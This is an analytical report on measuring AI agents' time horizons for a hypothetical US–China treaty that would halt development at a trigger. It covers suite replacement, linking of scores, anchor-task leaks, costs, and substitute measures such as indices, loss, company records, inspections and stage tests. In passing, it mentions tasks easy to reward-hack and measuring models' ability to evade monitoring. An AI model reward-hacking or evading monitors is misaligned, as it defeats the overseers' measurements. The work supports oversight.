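An international network of government AI institutes has some practice in running tests together. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the first exercise, in which members tested one model on two software platforms and compared how differences in method affected the results. The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.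 CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the governments have since agreed to focus on the science of measurement and to change the network's name.

These exercises are useful preparation for agreeing on scaffolds, scoring and human baselines. They provide little evidence about testing between rivals, because the members were trying to align their methods rather than catch one another cheating. UK AISI's list of participants in the agent exercise includes neither China nor the United States. No joint exercise appears to have used tasks that take people a week or more.

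### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, also describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

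Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that month to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

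US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). His remark is the nearest thing to cooperation on testing between the two countries. Such an exchange could cover how to time people or score an agent's work without revealing any tasks. As of December 2026, no announced US–China channel provides for shared tasks, joint tests or inspection of each other's results.

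## How often must the tasks be replaced, and can scores stay comparable?

METR has published three suites in 20 months, and TH1.1 shows how quickly models can outgrow one. METR warned 99 days after releasing TH1.1 that its readings above 16 hours were unreliable, and released TH2 196 days after the warning. During those 196 days, METR had no published suite that could measure the leading models, and horizons grew about 3.4-fold at the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

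### How long a suite lasts

At that pace, horizons rise tenfold in a year and pass from a working week to a working month in 7.4 months. A suite that takes six months to build meets models with horizons 3.2 times as long as when work began. It stays useful until the leading horizon reaches the suite ceiling, the length above which it has too few tasks for a reliable reading:

useful life = d × log2(C / H) − B

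Here d is the doubling time in months, C is the ceiling, H is the leading horizon when building starts, and B is the building time in months.

A suite with a higher ceiling should last longer, but it takes longer to build. TH1.1's ceiling was about half the length of its longest task, so a one-month ceiling needs some two-month tasks. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon and allows two months for design, then one trial run of the longest tasks, then one timed attempt.

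| Suite ceiling | Longest tasks | Leading horizon reaches the ceiling after | Building takes | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 7.4 months | 6 months | 1.4 months |
| 1.5 months | 3 months | 9.5 months | 8 months | 1.5 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 11.0 months | 10 months | 1.0 month |
| 3 months | 6 months | 13.1 months | 14 months | none |

Under these assumptions, no suite begun at a 40-hour horizon lasts more than about seven weeks. Doubling the length of the tasks doubles the time people need to attempt them, but models need only another 3.6 months to catch up. If evaluators estimated how long the longest tasks take people instead of timing them, a suite could last up to about five months.

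Models can begin to saturate a suite even before its release. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a set of tasks that require a model to recreate existing software. A METR employee, replying to the April 2026 post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, says models seem to have partly saturated MirrorCode during its development. MirrorCode also turned out to be less representative of the tasks already in METR's suite.

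### The limit on timing people

Suppose a person starts a baseline today, when the leading horizon is 40 hours. The table shows how long that person needs and when models reach the task's length.

| Task length | Models reach it after | One person needs | Person finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.4 months | 1 month | 6.4 months ahead |
| 5 months | 15.8 months | 5 months | 10.8 months ahead |
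| 12 months | 20.3 months | 12 months | 8.3 months ahead |
| 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | at the same time |
| 36 months | 26 months | 36 months | 10 months late |

Two years of full-time work is about 4,000 hours. Over the same 24 months, a leading horizon that starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would also grow to about 4,000 hours (40 × 2^(24/3.6)). For any longer task, models would reach a 50% success rate before the first person had finished it.

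This calculation assumes that the trend continues, that one person works alone, and that building takes no time. The last assumption is generous, and allowing for two months of design and a trial run before the timed attempt cuts the limit from 24 months to about eight. The limit would be about four years if horizons doubled every 196 days, as they did between 2019 and 2025, and a year and a half if they doubled every 89 days, METR's fastest published estimate.

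The practical limit may be much lower. According to another reply to the April post, the incomplete baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years, and the difficulty of building and timing tasks will probably grow exponentially. The reply suggests that METR may soon be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether a model's horizon exceeds, say, 200 hours. A one-month trigger is only slightly below 200 hours.

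### Do teams escape the limit?

If a project would take one person two years and a quarter of the work has to happen in sequence, eight people who divide the rest perfectly can finish it in 8.3 months. But work that people can do in parallel does not make a task longer in METR's sense, so this project would not count as a two-year task. If all the work had to happen in sequence, extra people would not speed it up.

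Evaluators could time the stages separately by having 24 people each do one month of the project at the same time, starting from a correct copy of the earlier work. Somebody would first have to finish the project to supply those copies, which would take the two years the method was meant to save. An existing project could supply them, but a model may have trained on it. Newcomers also need time to learn the project. If each spent an extra week on this, the recorded length would be 24% too long.

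A treaty could instead use a team's calendar time or total hours. The horizon would then measure how large a project an AI system can complete, perhaps with many copies working together, rather than how long it can sustain one line of work. This may be closer to what the parties fear, since a laboratory automating its research would run many copies.

### Why new tasks move old scores

When METR replaced its first suite with TH1.1, the horizons of existing models changed, although the models themselves had not.

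| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to chance. Switching testing software had little effect. On the new suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 minutes with the new software. The 73 added tasks were HCAST tasks that had passed METR's quality checks only after the original study. METR also removed or repaired tasks that were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored.

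Six of the seven new scores fall within the old 95% intervals, but this is a lenient test of comparability. The intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas METR kept 155 of the original 170 in some form, so the scores should have moved less than they would with entirely new tasks.

Under a treaty, changes of this size could decide whether development stops. If a new suite raised horizons as much as TH1.1 raised GPT-5's, an unchanged model that scored 36 hours on the old suite would score 56 on the new one and cross a 40-hour trigger. A rise like Opus 4.5's would leave the same model just under 40 hours. A fall like that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 would take a model from 60 hours to 26, below the trigger, and release its developer from a halt.

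Readers can also mistake a revision for a change in AI progress. Part of the apparent speed-up in TH1.1 came from the change of tasks, although the post *METR Time Horizons* described METR's much faster estimates of progress as the most relevant news in that version. When METR combined the new scores with TH1 scores for three early models, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

### Linking an old suite to a new one

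Exam boards also have to keep scores comparable whenever they write a new exam. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that they link two exams through anchors, which are usually questions that appear in both or people who take both. Analysts then rescale one exam's scores so that the anchors' results match. AI evaluators can use both kinds of anchor, since a model can attempt two task suites without getting tired or remembering the first.

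For time horizons, a simple link between two suites is:

log2(new horizon) = α + β × log2(old horizon)

If β is 1, every model's horizon changes by the same factor, so one conversion factor is enough. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) fitted this line to seven models scored on both TH1 and TH1.1. The slope β was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a model with twice another's horizon on TH1 would have about 2.3 times the other's horizon on TH1.1. The true slope could be steeper, because the method treats the TH1 scores as exact and errors in those scores tend to flatten the line.

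An uncertain slope matters most when the trigger is far above the scores of the models used to link the suites. Suppose two later suites had the same relationship and agreed at 16 hours. A score of 167 hours on the old suite would correspond to 271 hours on the new one, but Costa's interval would allow anything from 175 to 417 hours. Costa estimates that seven models give an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models with similar noise and a similar spread of scores.

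METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models. It left out the others because they had little bearing on the trend, needed major changes to their scaffolds, or were no longer publicly available. METR tested two models on the new tasks just before their developer withdrew them. A treaty could require developers to keep old models available for testing.

Analysts can also link many tests at once. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) places 733 versions of AI models on one scale using 40 tests from 2024 to 2026. This works because some models have scores on tests from different periods. GPT-4o, for example, was released in May 2024 and has scores on 17 of the 40. The method gives a saturated test less weight when estimating the ability of the strongest models. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) fits a separate curve from ability to expected score for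 each test, so easy and hard tests can share a scale. Its basic version assumes that every test ranks models in the same order.

These methods need results from many models. The scale with 733 versions leaves out any test that fewer than 15 models have taken. METR added eight models to its chart in 94 days in early 2026. At that rate, a new suite would need almost six months to collect results from 15 models, and the leading horizon would have tripled by then.

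An ability scale could replace hours in the trigger. Nguyen and Fithian's plot of their estimates of each model's ability, suitably rescaled, was almost identical to METR's chart of horizons. Disputes over how long tasks take people would then matter less. But the scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary, so only the anchors would keep a score's meaning the same from one suite to the next.

### Anchor tasks wear out and leak

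An anchor task helps compare two suites only while models sometimes fail it. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of attempts at the 82 TH1.1 tasks that take people less than four minutes, so those tasks are almost useless for comparing suites on strong models. METR left 102 of its original tasks unchanged in TH1.1. If these include all 66 SWAA tasks, only 36 of the 102 take a person more than half a minute.

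At a slope of 0.6, a 40-hour anchor task gives 42% as much information about a model with a 400-hour horizon as a 400-hour task would. For a model with a 4,000-hour horizon, it gives 7% as much as a 4,000-hour task would. At the reported pace of horizon growth, an anchor is useful for about a year and nearly useless after two. Evaluators would have to link each suite to the next, and the errors would accumulate. If each link is uncertain by a factor of 1.25, a chain of four is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6, even if the errors are independent.

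Anchors are also the tasks most likely to leak, because evaluators give them to more models than other tasks. Suppose evaluators run each suite on 15 models, and each run of a task has a 1% chance of leaking it. A task used in one suite then has a 14% chance of leaking, while an anchor used in three has a 36% chance.

A leaked anchor can distort the whole scale. Suppose new models would pass half of the anchors without leaked answers but pass 70% with them. At a slope of 0.6, the anchors make the models' horizons look 2.7 times too long. The leak doesn't help the models on the new tasks, so the analyst concludes that those tasks are harder than expected from their human times and rescales them upwards. Every later model tested on the new suite then gets too high a score, even if it has never seen the leaked answers.

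Costa recommends testing the same panel of open-weight models repeatedly. Evaluators can run these models offline, and a later leak of the tasks cannot change the saved weights. METR has already measured several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

The panel would need regular additions, because old open-weight models fail nearly all long tasks. If the newest model in it is six months behind the frontier, that model should still pass about 27% of tasks that the leading model passes half the time, which is enough to be useful. A model two years behind would pass fewer than 2% of them.

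### Rules for revising a suite

METR says that updating its suite without rigid selection criteria showed how important it is to define the distribution of tasks. A treaty's evaluators could build 250 tasks together and divide them by lottery into two suites of 125. Any difference in difficulty between the suites would then be due to chance. But the second suite would sit in storage while models improved and the builders' ideas of realistic work went out of date.

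The timing rules would also have to stay the same. METR estimates that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, and considers consistency more important than the particular choice. Tom Cunningham of METR also raised the concern, described in its January note, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if the estimated times of the longer tasks are all too high or all too low. Each new suite with a larger share of estimated times would carry the same risk.

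Evaluators could also run the old and new suites side by side for several months. The treaty would need a rule for models that exceed the trigger on only one suite. Suppose a model's true horizon is exactly at the trigger and the errors in the two suites are independent. Requiring both scores to exceed the trigger gives a 25% chance of a halt, while requiring only one gives 75%. Averaging the two scores on a logarithmic scale gives 50%, which favours neither halting nor continuing.

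Evaluators have to start running both suites before the old one saturates. TH1.1 can't measure time horizons above 16 hours, so they can't use it to check TH2's estimate for a model with a 40-hour horizon. They can link the two suites using weaker models, but they have to extrapolate that link to frontier models.

Corrections to the analysis need a separate rule. Before METR fixed its mistaken penalty on steep curves in March 2026, anyone could have detected the problem by simulating models with known horizons and checking whether the analysis program recovered them. The treaty could allow only corrections that bring the program's estimates closer to the known horizons in an agreed set of simulations. Neither government could then approve or block a correction simply because of its effect on a real model's estimated horizon.

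### How existing benchmarks renew themselves

Many benchmark developers replace the whole test. MMLU-Pro succeeded MMLU with different questions that have more answer options and require more reasoning. Versions of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests, came out in 2019, 2025 and 2026. A new test gives models room to improve again, but its scores are hard to compare with the old ones. For six models tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa found slopes between 0.98 and 1.98, depending on the scale used for the scores. A treaty would therefore have to specify both the scale and the method for linking old and new scores.

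Others repair or refresh a test that is still in use. Epoch AI, for example, corrected FrontierMath in June 2026. The LiveBench team planned to add and update questions every month in its general test for language models to limit contamination. Costa points out that refreshed and repaired tests still need explicit links between versions to measure progress over time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so new ones can replace old ones as the old ones saturate. Nguyen and Fithian note that the trade-off for this flexibility is a less interpretable score, because the index is not tied to an outside unit such as human time.

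Most of these tests consist of short questions, each of which a mathematician or programmer can write and check in hours or days. If month-long tasks were replaced every month, work on each new set would have to begin at least half a year ahead.

### A year's replacement programme

Evaluators with a suite of 125 month-long tasks would have to replace some of them every year, even if models never outgrew the suite. METR removed 15 of its 170 original tasks when it introduced TH1.1 ten months later, and the same share of 125 would be 11. If a rival's inspectors also open 12 tasks a year, the total is 23 before any leaks. Replacing a third of the suite each year is therefore close to a minimum, and frequent testing could justify replacing all of it.

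The cost estimate below allows three months of work to design and build each task, two months for two reference solutions, one month for a trial run, and two and a half months for timed attempts, since only about 40% of those attempts may succeed. The total is eight and a half working months per task, or about $204,000 at $143.61 an hour.

| Share replaced each year | Tasks | Working hours | Person-years | Cost |
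|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 42 | 60,000 | 30 | $8.6 million |
| Half | 63 | 89,000 | 45 | $12.8 million |
| All | 125 | 177,000 | 89 | $25.5 million |

Linking would add about $4.7 million if 31 older models were each run once on 63 new tasks, at $2,400 a run. The biggest uncertainty is the three months allowed for design. That figure is a guess, because nobody appears to have published the cost of building a month-long task. If design took six months, replacing half the suite would cost $17.4 million before linking.

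These sums are small for a government, but it would be hard to find enough skilled people to do 45 person-years of work every year. The METR employee who replied to the April post also says that money is not the only difficulty in making long tasks.

The budget stays roughly constant only because the trigger is fixed. A suite that kept up with the leading models would need tasks ten times as long each year. By the same calculation, a ten-month task would cost about $2 million, and 125 of them would cost $255 million. Even a suite with a one-month trigger needs some longer tasks, to show where models above the trigger begin to fail. If a fifth of the tasks took five months instead of one, the programme would cost 80% more.

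The schedule is tightest before the first suite is ready. Even with enough people working in parallel, a month-long task takes at least six months to build: three for design and one each for the reference solutions, the trial and the timed attempt. If work began when the leading horizon was 40 hours, the tasks would be ready about six weeks before models reached the trigger. One extra trial would take up most of those six weeks. If a halt then held, horizons would stop rising, and evaluators would need new tasks mainly to replace those that had leaked, proved faulty or been opened by inspectors.

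AI could eventually do some of the work of building tasks. METR has not found any of the models' evaluation designs useful so far, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If models could design the tasks and write the reference solutions, the labour per task would fall by about 60% and the minimum schedule would fall from six months to two. The trial and the timed attempt would still take a person a month each. Evaluators would also have to run the model on their own machines, because otherwise its developer would receive every task before the test.

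## What could stand in for month-long tasks if too few can be made?

If month-long tasks were built too late, treaty parties would need other evidence of what a model can do. They could use the model's scores on shorter tests, its results on separate stages of a long project, company records of the model's work, or reports from inspectors inside the company. None of these directly measures a one-month horizon, and some are much easier for a rival to check than others.

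### Turning an index into hours

Epoch AI computes its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by finding the ability for each model and the difficulty for each benchmark that best reproduce the models' scores. METR has its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), whose method Kinniment and colleagues describe in an appendix to their November report.

Neither index is in hours. To convert a score, an analyst can take models that have both an index score and a measured time horizon, and fit a line:

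log2 h = c + I / k

Here h is the horizon, I is the index score, c is a constant, and k is the number of index points per doubling of the horizon.

Small differences in k have a large effect at horizons of a month. Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, called AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists AECI scores of 127 for GPT-4o, 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 149 for o3. When METR ran these models on the TH1.1 tasks in its new testing software, their horizons were 5, 57 and 119 minutes. The table shows the line through each pair of models, extended to a horizon of one working month.

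| Models that set the line | Points per doubling | Score equivalent to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.7 | 168 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 4.8 | 180 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | 8.5 | 203 |

GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index. If the two scales match, the first line puts its time horizon half a doubling short of a month, and the last line puts it more than four doublings short. A serious conversion would use dozens of models and narrow this range, but it would still extend a line beyond the longest measured tasks, where Nguyen and Fithian warned that difficulty could level off.

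A single overall score also hides differences between fields. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. At 4.8 points per doubling, that gap corresponds to a 2.4-fold difference in time horizon. Claude Fable 5.1 trails Astra by two points overall but leads it by three in software engineering, so the choice of index could decide which company has to halt first. The software score is probably more relevant to a treaty concerned with automated AI research.

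A rival can check an index fairly easily, because many benchmarks are public and any government can run them on a released model. But developers can train on public benchmarks, and they control access to unreleased models. The parties would also have to agree on a version of the index, because Epoch revises its method. Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the latest revision gives better-justified margins of error and lets analysts compare models directly.

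### When the indices and pretraining loss disagree

Another general measure of ability is pretraining loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text. For a text of N tokens, it is:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

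In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5, which cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

METR examined them in a note of 24 November and found that loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, depending on how it fitted the trend. Neither the ECI nor the MCI showed a matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish account of METR's work, also describes a second note, from 5 December, which offers a possible explanation. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas benchmarks usually let a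 model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A model that makes better use of those extra tokens can score higher without a fall in loss. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from better use of tokens and its 2026 gains mostly from pretraining, loss would drop suddenly while the indices kept rising steadily. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

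In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. As oaoage reports them, the drawbacks are that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, that a developer can shift it by changing the training mix or the test format, and that capping it could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

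Kaplan's figures support the first point well. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but their AECI scores are 127 and 142.5. If time horizon doubles with every 4.8 AECI points, o1's horizon would be about nine times as long as GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but an AECI score 12 points lower.

Loss would therefore make a poor trigger by itself, but rivals could measure it in the secure enclaves described earlier much more easily than they could run a month-long task there. Computing it takes a single pass through a text, with no agent, scaffold or simulated workplace. The parties would first need a shared secret text. Each company currently uses its own, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not their levels.

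### Records of real work inside companies

AI developers already give their models long, untidy work and can record how often the models succeed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers spending on agents, how researchers use their time, the number of experiments and the company's own version of the ECI.

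According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail about 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

Naam's comparison of company data with benchmarks, introduced in the fourth section, implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work. If that figure and the 46% describe the same agents, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours and the slope of the success curve is about 0.4. An agent with that curve would complete about one in five tasks that take three working days. So both of OpenAI's statements can be true, since its agents sometimes complete such tasks but usually fail.

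The corresponding 80% horizon at Google is about nine minutes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

Naam compares these figures with horizons converted from ECI scores. When he matches the models, the converted horizons at 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, gives ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in either projection.

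One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may be the wrong index to convert. His comparison with *AI 2027* doesn't depend on the ECI, but it tests a forecast rather than a measurement. TH2 offers a better check. At a slope of 0.6, the converted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from the fourth section implies a 50% horizon of about 132 hours, more than three times the working week reported from TH2 in November. Even a slope of 1.0 would give 70 hours. The conversion therefore seems to overstate horizons on benchmark tasks too, even before accounting for how real work differs from them.

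Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Matching the models removes most of this problem. It lowers Google's ratio from 177 to 41, a drop about as sharp as OpenAI's. Anthropic's own records might still show a smaller gap. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

The fourth section discussed the last objection, that nobody could have fulfilled some of the requests. Allowing for it cut OpenAI's gap to nearly sevenfold. If the conversion also overstates horizons by a factor of 3.3, the gap falls to twofold. Both corrections are uncertain, but together they suggest that Naam's ratios reflect the index and the requests as much as the models' weakness at real work.

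Growth may also look slow because staff who see a model improve give it harder jobs, so its success rate can stay level while its ability rises. Sorting jobs by how long they take a human corrects for this only if jobs of the same length stay equally difficult.

A rival could hardly check such records. The company chooses the work, decides what counts as success and estimates how long a person would have needed. The logs also contain its research secrets. A company that wanted a low figure could have its staff give the AI harder tasks.

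Staff surveys are no better. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) concluded that a survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and calibrated answers were hard to get. Spending would be easier to audit, but it measures effort rather than output. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of agent computing a day. A month of an expert's time costs about that much at METR's usual rate, but spending the same amount on agents doesn't show that they did a month of expert work.

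### Inspectors with employee-like access

Inspectors who work inside a company can see unreleased models and question the people who build them. METR tried this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list of what METR received, including forecasts of a future model's results and data on pretraining and reinforcement learning.

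METR's headline estimate is that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The public evidence for this comes mainly from AECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

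METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without that contribution would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the parts of training that matter most, although researchers reported some "signs of life".

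Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. A rival government with the unredacted evidence might therefore reach a different conclusion in good faith.

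Access still revealed things that outsiders could not have learned. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

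The episode also shows why a treaty could have difficulty relying on inspectors. This kind of inspection measures how fast a company is progressing, so it can't establish whether a model has a horizon of 167 hours. The parties would need a different trigger, such as progress at twice the historical rate. A reading of 1.97 or an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 wouldn't settle whether a company had reached that rate.

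The inspectors' independence would need more protection as well. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticizing redactions could affect METR's future access. A treaty could forbid a company to cancel checks or recruit its inspectors. It would be much harder to stop a rival country's inspectors from learning secrets that would help laboratories at home.

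Inspectors could instead track a few agreed quantities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor these quantities. A government could read the figures without seeing the research behind them, but it would have to trust whoever collected them.

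### Testing a long task in stages

Evaluators who have only a few month-long projects could divide each one into shorter stages and test those separately. The third section introduced the horizon residual, Γ, which Peng and colleagues use to compare an agent's success on a whole task with the product of its success rates on the stages. Rearranging their formula gives a prediction for the whole:

P(whole) = q1 × q2 × … × qn × exp(−Γ)

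Evaluators would measure the stage success rates (the q's) in many short tests and take Γ from a smaller number of complete runs.

Suppose a month-long project has four stages of about a week each. With a residual of zero, a model that passes 84% of the stages completes half of the projects. With a residual of 0.5, it must pass 95% of the stages to complete half. If the residual is above 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, even a model that passes every stage is predicted to complete less than half of the projects. A model that does complete half must therefore have a residual of no more than 0.69, so evaluators can't safely apply a residual measured on last year's models to this year's.

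The residual also needs many complete runs. Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for its variance:

Var(Γ) ≈ Σ (1 − qi)/(mi × qi) + (1 − P)/(m0 × P)

Here mi is the number of attempts at stage i, P is the success rate on the whole task, and m0 is the number of complete runs. With 125 attempts at each of the four stages, an 84% success rate on each, and 30 complete runs of which half succeed, the standard error of Γ is 0.20. The complete runs contribute about 85% of the variance, so more stage tests would reduce the error only slightly. The true error would be larger if several attempts used the same project, because their results would be correlated.

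Stage tests are more useful for finding out where long runs go wrong. If r is the success rate on a stage when the agent arrives there through its own earlier work, the residual splits into one term per stage:

Γ = ln(q1/r1) + ln(q2/r2) + … + ln(qn/rn)

In their four-repair example, Peng and colleagues suppose terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. Most of the loss appears in the second and third repairs, though an earlier mistake may have caused it. Evaluators could then shorten or clear the agent's history to see whether the loss shrinks.

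The simple product works only when the stages form one path. If an agent can retry a stage or reach the goal by several routes, Peng and colleagues recommend simulating how it moves between possible states of the project. Both governments would have to accept that simulation. They would also have to fix the stages in advance, because how a project is divided is partly the designer's choice and affects the prediction. Peng and colleagues want evaluators to compute the prediction before seeing the results of complete runs.

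A rival could rerun stage tests faster than whole projects, since an agent working at five times human speed would need about eight hours for a week-long stage. But the correct starting point for each stage contains the solutions to the earlier ones, so anyone who obtained the files for the last stage would have most of the answer to the whole month-long task.

### Comparing the substitutes with direct measurement

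| Method | What it measures | Evidence so far | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Success on tasks of known human length | Horizons of about a week; measured human times for only five of TH1.1's 31 long tasks | Partly, by opening some tasks and watching the test |
| Capability index | Scores on many shorter tests | Many models and benchmarks, but a shaky conversion to a month | Yes, for public benchmarks and released models |
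| Company records | Success at work that staff assign | 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI | Hardly, because the company chooses the work and keeps the logs |
| Inspection | The pace of progress and AI's share in it | One company over eleven weeks, with most of the key evidence redacted | Only by trusting the inspectors or sending its own |
| Stage tests | Success on parts of a long task | Large drops when agents continue their own software work; no month-long trial | Yes, but sharing the files reveals solutions |

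Kaplan favours combining several measures. According to oaoage, these would cover a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, and Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and other companies. The parties to a treaty would still need a rule for conflicting results, which were common in 2026. OpenAI's loss was falling several times faster than before, but the ECI and MCI showed no matching change, and OpenAI's records of real work showed slow growth. If one alarming measure were enough for a halt, the noisiest measure would often trigger it, but if every measure had to be alarming, a developer could prevent a halt by influencing the one it controlled most easily.

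The substitutes could instead be used to decide when to run the few month-long tasks that exist. A high index score, a rise in stage results or an inspector's warning would require a developer to submit its model for a direct test on those tasks, and only that test could trigger the halt. An error in a substitute would then cause an unnecessary or late test.
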